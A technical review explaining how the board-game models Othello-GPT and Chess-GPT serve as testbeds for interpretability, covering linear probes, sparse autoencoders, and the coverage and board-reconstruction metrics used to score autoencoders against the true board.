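# Othello-GPT as a testbed for sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery

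## What is known in advance about the game models

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in the board game Othello. It is a transformer, the same type of network as the language models behind chatbots, and it was trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to find out whether such a network only memorises surface patterns or also forms some internal record of the process that produced its data. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, have since used it and a chess model of the same design to test their tools.

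Each layer of a language model turns each piece of text into a long vector of numbers, called activations, which interpretability researchers want to split into meaningful parts, or features. One widely used method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to do this without labels. Nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so nobody can check whether an SAE has found the right ones. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the substitutes the field had relied on, such as counting how few features are active at once or asking another language model to explain them. In toy data, the features are known because the experimenter puts them in by hand, but this leaves the network little to discover. Board games lie in between, because the network develops its own features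 from lists of moves, while a short program can compute the true board after every move.

### Two games, two models

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. The board starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player must place each disc on an empty square so that it traps at least one straight line of opposing discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. All trapped discs then flip to that player's colour. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

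Flipping makes the board hard to follow from a list of moves, because one disc can change the colour of others several squares away. Passes cause a smaller problem because the move list does not mark them (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026, *From States to Dynamics*). Counting odd and even moves gives the wrong player after a pass, so a program has to replay the game to know whose turn it is.

The standard Othello-GPT has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. Each layer contains 8 attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to later ones, and an MLP, a block of neurons that works on one move at a time. At each move, all layers read from and add to the same vector of 512 numbers, called the residual stream. The vocabulary is 60 moves, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of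 random legal moves, so there is no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability.

On games outside the training set, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. But when Cao and colleagues had the model generate 1,000 games by sampling one move after another, only 885 stayed legal throughout.

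Chess-GPT comes from *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024). It has the same 8 layers and width of 512, but it was trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, written as text and read one character at a time ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). Karvonen and colleagues report that 99.8% of its moves are legal. The original paper gives 99.6% for this model and 99.8% for a 16-layer version, though the 8-layer model also reached 99.8% in a separate test on 5,000 positions. Because the human players were trying to win, learning strategy as well as the rules should help Chess-GPT predict their moves.

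### Finding the board inside the model

Li and colleagues looked for the board state in the model's activations using probes, which are small classifiers. They trained each probe on labelled examples to predict from the activations after some layer whether a given square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had error rates of at least 20%. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network stayed above 25%. This suggested that the model stores the board in some nonlinear form.

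Linear probes recover the board state from Othello-GPT much more accurately when discs are labelled "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is, than when they are labelled black or white. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda) describes the clue, a layer 5 neuron that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another at odd moves, and to the reverse at even moves. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, so legality depends on whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. If the model encodes "mine" and "theirs", the direction that indicates a black disc flips its sign at every move, and no single linear probe for "black" can fit both odd and even moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared the two labelling schemes systematically.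 Linear probes for mine, theirs and empty reached 99.6% accuracy, against about 75% for linear probes with the colour labels.

Even if a probe scores highly, it may be computing the board itself from simpler information in the activations (in the extreme case, by reading off the moves and replaying the game), or the model may not use the information the probe finds. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found an example of the second case in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. They trained a one-layer Othello model and could read the board from it with a linear probe, but changing that board inside the model did not steer its predictions as it did in deeper models.

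Stronger evidence comes from editing the activations. Li and colleagues altered the activations of the 8-layer model until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position after the edit, counting both wrongly included and wrongly missing moves, against 2.68 without it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a simpler edit. They added the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the residual stream, which gave 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. The simplicity matters because an elaborate editing procedure could push the network into a state unlike anything in its normal operation. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas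 and Wattenberg, 2026) repeated both the probing and the editing, with 99% probe accuracy and close to zero errors even after editing several squares at once.

The chess result is similar but less clean. Karvonen's linear probes classify each square as empty or as one of six piece types in either colour (13 classes), with 99.1% accuracy on the 8-layer model and 75.0% on an untrained one. When Karvonen deleted a piece from the model's internal board, the share of its moves that were legal on the altered board rose from 41.0% to 90.4%, but the edit also blurred the model's representation of other pieces' positions.

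Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes can pick up spurious correlations and do not show how the information is arranged as a whole. They instead trained seven language models on Othello, aligned the models' internal representations with one another, and found them highly similar. This similarity supports the hypothesis that the models represent the board, but it does not show that any of them uses that representation.

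### How much the moves give away

Another weakness of probe accuracy, measured only later, is that much of an Othello board is easy to guess. A square that nobody has played on is empty, and a disc often still has the colour it had when it was placed. In October 2026, Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* tested how accurate such guesses can be by training classifiers on summaries of the move list, without simulating any flips or using Othello-GPT. Knowing only the move number and the square's position gives 0.62 accuracy, where chance is 0.46. Adding who played on the square and how long ago raises accuracy to about 0.80.

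Garg treats that last figure as a floor and asks what fraction of the remaining distance a probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves fully determine the board.

| Labels | Floor without flips | Linear probe | U, linear | Nonlinear probe | U, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white / empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
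| Mine / theirs / empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white is 74% accurate, which is worse than a baseline that records who placed each disc and ignores flips. Its accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model computes flips. The linear probe for mine and theirs does provide evidence, because it closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy.

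The 0.45 for nonlinear probes probably understates the original result. Garg trained on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did and calls the resulting scores lower bounds. The same formula gives about 0.91 for the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported. However, a summary that guessed at flips with a rough rule would raise the baseline and lower every score in the table. In both cases, 99% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 80% is easy to reach.

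### The sparse autoencoder and its scores

A probe finds what its maker decided to look for. An SAE gets no labels, which is why it appeals to people who study language models, where the labels do not exist. Given an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, it computes

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}_d .$$

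The encoder first computes one number $f_i$ for each feature, and the ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of the features' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, each of length 1 and weighted by its $f_i$. The SAE learns the directions, the matrix $W_e$, and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$. The dictionary contains many more directions than the activation has numbers. For the game models, Karvonen and colleagues used 4,096 or 8,192 directions for activations of 512 numbers.

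With so many directions to choose from, good reconstruction alone would be easy and would mean little. Training therefore minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1\,\big]$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the feature activations, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, so the loss falls when fewer features are active. Penalising the number of active features would be better in principle, but that number changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Penalising the sum instead is known to push activations below the values that would reconstruct best.

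Two scores need no knowledge of the game, and researchers report them for SAEs on any language model. L0 is the average number of features active on an input. Loss recovered measures what happens to the model's predictions when the SAE's reconstruction takes the place of the real activation:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{SAE}}-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

Here $H$ is the model's next-token prediction loss. $H_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, $H_0$ is the loss when the activation is set to zero, and $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss when the activation is left unchanged. A score of 1 means the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss, and 0 means it increases the loss as much as setting the activation to zero. An SAE could do well on both scores even if its features match nothing a person would recognise.

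The board allows a direct comparison. Take one feature as a detector for one fact, say "there is a knight on f3":

- Precision is the share of positions where the detector fires in which the fact is true.
- Recall is the share of positions where the fact is true in which the detector fires.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is high only if both are.
- AUROC is the probability that a random position where the fact is true gets a higher score than a random one where it is false; 0.5 is chance, and it needs no cut-off for "firing".

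Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If a knight is on f3 in 5% of positions, a detector that never fires is 95% accurate but has zero recall. Coverage and board reconstruction, the metrics Karvonen and colleagues designed for the game models, are both based on F1.

### Three kinds of ground truth

In this literature, "ground truth" refers to several things that are not equally certain. The state of the board is certain because anyone can replay the moves. That the model represents the board is inferred from probes and edits, and the evidence is very strong for Othello-GPT and somewhat weaker for Chess-GPT.

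Researchers only partly understand how the model computes the board and derives legal moves from it. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass along which squares players have used, which is nearly enough to tell empty squares from full ones (98.9% accuracy at that point). They also found that from about move 30 the model often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, so it may use a shortcut late in the game. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still changes its predictions at that stage, which suggests that it uses more than one mechanism. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 with compact rules about the board. Switching off the neurons for a given pattern only partly removed the matching moves from the predictions.

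A probe can read a white disc on d3 from the activations, but that does not imply that the model represents the disc with its own direction, so an SAE that has no feature for it has not clearly failed. Linear probes describe the board with 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each possible content of each square. Lee and colleagues reached the same 99% accuracy with fewer vectors, using one for each square and one for each of the three contents and combining them to represent the board. They could then recover the 192 probe directions from these vectors. If their scheme is closer to what the model does, a list of 192 separate features may be the wrong standard for judging an SAE, which affects how to interpret the low number of board features that the first SAEs recovered.

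## Does an autoencoder learn one feature per square?

Linear probes trained on labelled boards can read the contents of every square from Othello-GPT's activations. In 2024 Robert Huben and four colleagues tested whether an SAE would learn the same description without labels. If it did, its dictionary would contain 192 features, three for each of the 64 squares, such as "d3 is empty", "d3 is mine" and "d3 is theirs".

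### Nine facts out of 180

Huben and colleagues trained their own Othello-GPT with the standard 8 layers and width of 512, but on 640,000 games instead of 20 million. Their model was weaker than the original. About 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, and linear probes on its activations after layer 6 misclassified 10% of squares, compared with less than 1% for the original.

To compare probes with features, they treated each as a detector of a single fact and scored it by AUROC. A probe gives each square three scores, $a$, $b$ and $c$, one for each possible content, so they used $a - \tfrac{1}{2}(b+c)$ as the detector for the first content. They counted a fact as found if a detector's AUROC was above 0.9. The probes met this threshold for 180 of the 192 facts. The other 12 all concern the four centre squares, which are never empty.

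The SAE was trained on layer 6 activations from 100,000 games and had 1,024 features, twice the width of the activations. Its encoder and decoder shared one set of weights ("tied" weights). After training, about 122 features were active at a time, and the reconstruction left 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

Nine of its features passed the 0.9 cut-off, and all nine detected that a particular square was empty. This is one of the easiest facts to determine about an Othello board because it does not depend on flips. The best feature for a disc's owner scored 0.86, but it was for a corner, where discs can never flip and the move list also gives the answer directly. Away from the corners, the best score for a disc's owner was 0.83. The 0.9 cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but lowering it to 0.87 would not have added any features for a disc's owner.

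Huben and colleagues then trained the SAE ten times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Features for the same squares kept appearing, mainly the corners and the ring directly around the centre. In these runs, some corner features passed the threshold for telling the two players' discs apart, but no other features did. The inner ring may be easier to learn because players can use those squares from the first moves on, though Huben and colleagues did not test that explanation.

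Since the model's whole task is to predict legal moves, an SAE with 1,024 features could also learn one for each of the 60 possible moves. Several features scored well as detectors of legal moves, but the distributions of their activations showed that several of them were detecting empty squares. A legal move needs an empty square, and empty squares are often legal moves, so a feature that detects empty squares scores well on both.

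One feature had a clear meaning even though it matched no single square. It was strongly active when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and weakly active when the neighbouring squares from E2 to E6 all did. Huben and colleagues found it by looking at the boards that activated it most. They could not inspect most of the 1,024 features this way, so counting only the features that match single squares may miss others with equally clear meanings.

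### Earlier layers and other kinds of sparsity

Readers of the report suggested using separate encoder and decoder weights and trying earlier layers. Huben did both, and the count rose from 9 to 33 of 180. Most of the gain came from changing the layer. With tied weights, layers 2 to 4 already had the most square detectors, and untying the weights added a few more. The autoencoders still missed nearly all the squares between the inner ring and the edge of the board.

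The low count is probably not due to the weakness of Huben's model. Andy Arditi and others in a research programme led by Neel Nanda had trained SAEs of various sizes on layer 6 of Li and colleagues' original model. They reported very similar results but did not publish a count.

The figure of 33 is slightly too high, as Quaisley (2024), in *Research Report: Alternative Sparsity Methods for Sparse Autoencoders with OthelloGPT*, points out, because it counts two features separately even when both detect the same fact. Quaisley repeated the training on layer 3 of Huben's model and got 35 features by that method of counting, which covered 29 distinct facts. Quaisley then replaced the standard penalty with other ways of keeping the SAE sparse:

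| How the SAE is kept sparse | Distinct facts found, of 180 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Penalty on the sum of activations (standard) | 29 |
| Penalty on a smoothed count of active features | 38 |
| Keep the *k* largest activations, set the rest to zero | 34 |
| Keep the *k* largest, shrink the rest | 45 |
| The same, with *k* chosen for each input | 43 |

Autoencoders trained with two other penalties found 21 and 28. Quaisley chose the settings partly by guesswork and regards the numbers as leads for further study, so the ranking may not be reliable. The first two rows still differ by enough to show that sparsity matters a great deal. Even the best method in the table missed three quarters of the facts.

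One researcher who had trained SAEs on the original model suggested that single squares are easier to find in earlier layers because by the last layers the model mostly has to determine which moves are valid, so its features combine several squares and the contents of any one square matter less. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured the effect of depth in a smaller model with 6 layers and a 6×6 board. For each SAE feature, Zhang fitted a decision tree, a chain of at most ten yes-or-no questions about the game, to predict when the feature is active. In the first layer, 35.8% of features matched such a rule almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99), and the share fell with every layer, to 6.8% in the last.

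Linear probes improved instead, from 79.0% accuracy in the first layer to 98.0% in the fifth. So the board gets easier to read from the activations as a whole, even though a typical feature gets harder to describe. Some of the fall comes from testing more features, 4,108 in the last layer compared with 617 in the first. The last layer had more near-perfect matches, 280 compared with 221. The clean SAE features that Zhang describes individually all indicate that nobody has yet played on certain squares, and Huben's nine features indicate the same easy kind of fact.

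In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with linear probes at all 8 layers of a full-size Othello-GPT. Their probes also became more accurate with depth. For the SAEs, they took the 50 best features with AUROC above 0.7 from each of ten random seeds and tallied the squares those features detected. Corners and edges stood out in layer 1, and the central squares, where discs flip often, also became prominent in layers 2 and 4. The probe maps showed no such structure, and they concluded that SAEs separate the model's features more cleanly than probes do.

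Only a closer comparison could establish that.

The SAE maps count features, while the probe maps count neurons whose weights point in roughly the same direction as a probe, so they measure different things. An AUROC of 0.7 is also a much looser standard than Huben's 0.9. The maps also don't show how many squares have their own feature.

Du and colleagues also looked for features that track whether a disc is stable, meaning that no later move can flip it, which earlier work had not examined. Features with AUROC above 0.8 for stability were most common in layers 2 to 4. One feature in layer 2 passed this threshold for 24 squares. Stable discs accumulate as the game goes on, so a feature that only tracked how full the board is could also pass for many squares. Du and colleagues acknowledge that these features may instead respond to arrangements of discs in corners and along edges. The pattern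 also varied between their two seeds. In the second, two features still passed for five to seven squares each in every layer from 5 to 8.

### "All types" of features

In the same year, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) reported in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* that their dictionaries contain all types of features that earlier researchers had found with probes. This claim is compatible with the low counts, because one example is enough to establish a type. A feature for "e2 is mine" and another for "f1 is theirs" cover two types, even if most other squares have no feature. He and colleagues did not count how many of the 192 facts had a feature, so their dictionaries could still score as low as Huben's.

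The experiments also differ in ways that could change the count. He and colleagues used a model with 6 layers and a width of 128. They trained their dictionaries on the output of each attention and MLP block, which contains only what that block adds to the residual stream, whereas Huben used the whole stream. Information about one square may be clearer in the output of the block that adds it. The two agree on the effect of depth, since He and colleagues found their board features mainly in the middle layers.

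### Should the SAE have found them?

Joseph Bloom, another interpretability researcher, disputed that the SAE had failed, since a successful probe does not show that the model uses one variable per square. Nobody understood Othello-GPT's circuits well enough to know which variables it uses, and Bloom argued that researchers cannot choose them. Bloom also thought the report's claims about language models in general were too strong, and Huben toned down the wording.

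Bloom's other argument concerns the SAE's training. The sparsity penalty favours features that stand for combinations of squares, even if the model itself stores each square separately. Suppose the model adds one vector of length 1 to the residual stream for each of $k$ discs, all at right angles to one another. An SAE can rebuild the sum in two ways:

- With one feature per disc, each has activation 1, and the penalty is proportional to $k$.
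- With a single feature that points along the sum, the activation is $\sqrt{k}$, and so is the penalty.

For a line of five discs, the sparsity penalty is 5 with five separate features and about 2.2 with one combined feature, for the same reconstruction. The combined feature fits badly when one of the five discs has the other colour, so it is worth including in the dictionary only if the whole pattern is common. Such patterns are often common in Othello because every move turns a line of discs to one colour. Quaisley therefore suggests that SAEs should find fewer single-square features in Othello than in a game like chess, where the pieces are less constrained.

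Chess-GPT has a similar problem. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg studied 30 features that Karvonen and colleagues' metrics had identified as detecting when the player to move is in check. Many turned out to be narrower. One responded to check from a knight, another to check from a rook or queen at the side, and some were active only at a particular point in the text of a move. Each is reliable when active but misses most other checks. Nearly all 30 also stopped activating when Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the "+" sign that marks check in the text, although the board position was the same. A feature can therefore closely match a fact about the board while depending on something other than the position.

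Huben agreed that researchers cannot choose a model's categories, but thought this was why the result matters. Othello-GPT might contain one description of the board that people understand and another that they don't. An SAE could then return many interpretable features and still miss the description people were looking for. Huben worried that the same thing could happen in a far more capable AI system, where nobody would have a list of squares to check the features against.

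Later evidence makes a second copy of the board unlikely, at least in linear form. Singh and colleagues trained a probe for each square on layer 5 of Othello-GPT, removed that probe's directions from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the level of random guessing among three options. An SAE that reconstructs the activations well must therefore reproduce those directions by combining its features. A low count then means either that the SAE loses the information about most squares or that it keeps the information but spreads it over several features. Huben had not measured loss recovered, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

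Bloom's argument about sparsity favours the second explanation and implies that small combinations of SAE features should recover squares that no single feature does. If an SAE has one feature for "A and B" and another for "A and not B", each misses the cases that the other covers, but together they detect A perfectly. Bloom proposed testing this by training probes on a few SAE features at a time. Huben thought SAEs could plausibly fail in this way and wanted someone to test it.

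Zhang gives an example of this spreading in the 6×6 model, where ten features in the fifth layer's SAE had rules involving an opposing disc on the same square. When Zhang switched off all ten in one position from one game, the probability of moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20.0% to 34.1%. Switching off an unrelated feature raised it only to 20.4%. Across the whole board, Karvonen and colleagues got a best Othello score of 0.52 when they used only the best single feature for each fact, and 0.95 when they used all the precise features.

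## Scoring autoencoders against the true board

The Othello scores of 0.52 and 0.95 come from two metrics, coverage and board reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues designed them so that a program could grade an SAE without anyone inspecting its features. This let them compare more than 500 SAEs for each game, all trained on activations from after the sixth layer.

### From a feature to a score

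Both metrics need a list of board state properties (BSPs). A BSP is a function that takes a board and returns 1 if a given fact about it is true and 0 otherwise. The chess list has one BSP for each of the twelve kinds of piece (six types in two colours) on each square, which makes 8 × 8 × 12 = 768. The Othello list has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128, with one BSP for the player's own disc and one for the opponent's disc on each square. Neither list includes whether a square is empty, the only kind of fact that Huben's first SAE detected well.

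A BSP is either true or false, but a feature can be active to any degree, so it needs a cut-off. Karvonen and colleagues record the highest value $f_i^{\max}$ that each feature reaches and treat the feature as "on" when it exceeds some fraction $t$ of that value:

$$\phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_i(\mathbf{x}) > t\, f_i^{\max}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The cut-off $t$ takes ten values from 0 to 0.9, and the best is usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Raising it tends to make a detector more precise but also makes it miss more cases. When one chess feature that Karvonen examined was active at all, there was a white knight on f3 98% of the time and a black bishop on g4 79% of the time. When the feature was above half its maximum, the bishop was there 98% of the time.

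Coverage finds the best single detector for each fact and averages their F1 scores over the list $\mathcal{G}$:

$$\text{coverage} = \max_t \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}} \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

A score of 1 means that every fact has a feature that detects it perfectly. The original formula has the choice of $t$ inside the sum, which would give each fact its own cut-off. But the accompanying text describes one cut-off for the whole SAE, and Cao and colleagues also define the score with a single cut-off.

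Board reconstruction can use several features to detect the same BSP. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to label each feature with every BSP that it detects with a precision of at least 0.95. A feature can get several labels or none. In 1,000 other games, they then predict that a BSP is true whenever any feature with that label is on. They do not consider recall when labelling, so a feature that fires only in one common arrangement of pieces can still contribute.

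Suppose a certain piece stands on a certain square in 100 of the positions tested. Feature A fires in 60 positions and is correct in 58. Feature B fires in 40 and is correct in 39, including 35 that A missed.

| Detector | Fires | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| B | 40 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| A or B | 96 | 93 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

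Coverage would use only feature A and score this fact at 0.73. Reconstruction would combine both features, since both are precise enough, and score it at 0.95.

The example computes F1 for one fact over many positions. The published reconstruction score instead computes F1 over all the pieces on each board and then averages over boards, so common placements affect it more than rare ones. Coverage gives a placement that almost never occurs the same weight as a common one, such as a king on its usual square after castling. This difference may also contribute to the gap between the two scores.

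### How much of the board the autoencoders recover

The best scores for pieces and discs on squares were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For Othello, a reconstruction score of 0.95 means the SAE keeps most of the information about the squares but spreads it over several features, as expected from Bloom's argument. The chess SAEs fall further short of the probes. Another table in the same paper lists only 0.41 for their coverage and 0.67 for their reconstruction, and the paper does not explain the difference. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that SAEs do not capture everything the model represents. However, the shortfall may overstate how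 much information is lost, because the reconstruction rule ignores any feature with precision below 0.95, even if a probe could combine several such features into an accurate prediction.

The Othello coverage score may also be too low. Cao and colleagues point out that the scoring code divides by 192 facts but scores only 128, because it leaves out the empty squares. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.667. The probe's score of 0.99 is above that maximum, so it must come from a different calculation. If the SAE's published score of 0.52 has the same problem, its average F1 over the 128 facts is 0.78, and the true gap between probe and SAE is less than half the published gap.

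### Scores that need a control

For chess, Karvonen and colleagues also drew up a list of facts that matter for strategy or for the legality of moves, based on their own knowledge of the game and on earlier research on the chess program AlphaZero. The results for six of them vary widely:

| Fact | Probe | SAE coverage | SAE reconstruction | Coverage, random weights | Reconstruction, random weights |
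|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| There is a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

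En passant is a pawn capture in chess that is legal only on the move right after an opposing pawn advances two squares. An SAE trained without labels found a good detector for this rare condition, while the same method found no such detector in the model with random weights.

The score for the queen is just as good but means little, since the SAE on the random-weight model does almost as well. Queens tend to leave the board as a game goes on, so a feature that tracks the move number can often predict whether the queen is still there. Scores for castling rights have a similar problem, because castling has its own notation in the text.

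The SAEs score low on forks (attacks on several major pieces at once) and pins (pieces that cannot move without exposing their king), but the probes do badly on them too. Chess-GPT may not represent these properties linearly, or at all, in which case an SAE could not recover them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends, as a general rule, checking whether the model represents a property before interpreting low coverage.

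Coverage can also give a high score to a feature that detects nothing. If a fact is true in a fraction $p$ of positions, a feature that is always on has precision $p$ and recall 1, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$, or 0.52 when $p$ is 35%. This could explain why "can give check" scores 0.52 with random weights. The trained model's 0.54 is only 0.02 higher than an always-on feature would score. The precision rule in board reconstruction excludes such features.

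Comparison with a random-weight model does not reveal every shortcut. The features behind the perfect score for check depend on the "+" sign in the text, and a trained model can learn to carry that sign forward to the next move, while an untrained one has not learned to. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign, Chess-GPT still made legal moves about 60% of the time, more than they would expect if it had lost track of the check entirely, so it seems to have other information about check that these features do not carry.

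Karvonen and colleagues found another shortcut themselves and removed it. Early in a chess game most pieces are still on their starting squares, so much of the board can be predicted from how far into the game's text the model is. An SAE on the first layer, where probes find very little about the board, reached a reconstruction score of 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted. It scored 0.01 without those pieces, so Karvonen and colleagues excluded them from all the chess results.

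### Annealing the sparsity penalty

The metrics were meant to help people build better SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues used them to test a training method of their own, *p*-annealing. It changes the standard penalty, the sum of the activations, by raising each activation to a power $p$ that falls during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \lambda_s \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})^{p_s}$$

Here $s$ is the training step. At $p=1$ this is the standard penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, every active feature adds the same amount however strong it is, so the penalty approaches a count of active features. Karvonen and colleagues stop at $p=0.2$, where one feature with an activation of 4 adds about 1.3 to the penalty, while four features with an activation of 1 each add 4 in total. Under the standard penalty, both cases would add 4. A low $p$ therefore favours a few strong features and puts little pressure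 on them to shrink.

Starting with a low $p$ does not work well, because training tends to get stuck in poor solutions. The method keeps $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then lowers it steadily. Changing $p$ also changes the size of the penalty, so $\lambda$ has to change with it:

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\,\frac{\sum f_i^{\,p_s}}{\sum f_i^{\,p_{s+1}}}$$

The sums run over recent batches, and the adjustment keeps the total penalty on those batches constant. With a fixed $\lambda$, the penalty was far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than with no annealing.

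The main alternative was the Gated SAE, a Google DeepMind design that separates choosing which features are active from calculating their strength. This also reduces shrinkage, but each pass through the network takes 50% more computation. SAEs trained with *p*-annealing beat standard ones on both the old and the new metrics. Their coverage was comparable to that of Gated SAEs, although Gated SAEs recovered more of the chess model's loss. Elsewhere the paper describes *p*-annealing as clearly better on the new metrics, so it is unclear which of the two performed better.

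Dictionary size is the clearest case where the new metrics revealed a difference that the old ones missed. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones had higher coverage and board reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues had expected larger SAEs to be better because they have more capacity, and they take the result as a sign that the metrics work. However, some of the advantage may be automatic, because coverage is based on the best match for each fact in the whole dictionary, and doubling the dictionary doubles the number of candidates.

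### Do the scores still separate designs?

Matryoshka SAEs, a later and well-known design, did not stand out on either metric. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several nested dictionaries at once. The first group of features must reconstruct the activation on its own, the first two groups must do so together, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss sums these reconstruction errors. This should keep general features intact by preventing absorption, a problem in ordinary SAEs. For example, a feature for female names may stop firing on "Lily" once another feature covers that name.

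On Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, the nested design had a measured absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a similar SAE without nesting, at about 40 active features. It also did better on tests of finding and removing single concepts. On the chess model, Bussmann and colleagues, including Karvonen, found no significant difference from four other designs up to an L0 of about 150, and slightly worse scores above that. They note that 150 active features is a lot for activations of only 512 numbers, and they give more weight to the language model results because that model is closer to real applications.

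The chess result is a little surprising, because absorption should lower coverage. If a "knight on f3" feature stays off in common openings that have their own features, its recall falls, and a design that reduces absorption should score higher. Something else may limit coverage in Chess-GPT, or the nested design may not reduce absorption there.

Some of the evidence from Gemma-2-2B has also weakened since. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the standard tests for SAEs on language models and advises against using the two concept-removal tests, partly because their scores can fall as an SAE trains longer. The audit did not cover the absorption measure. Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design. On most metrics, the random seed and when the measurement was taken mattered more than the variant, so similar SAEs can be hard to tell apart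 on language models as well as on board games.

Cao and colleagues found larger differences among eight autoencoder designs on Othello-GPT. All had 8,192 features, and the versions they chose had similar sparsity (L0 between 184 and 260), but board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The comparison is not entirely even, because matching the sparsity moved some designs away from their best settings, and three of the eight SAEs trained on rescaled activations. Cao and colleagues also pool all squares and positions into one F1 score, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 0.95 from 2024.

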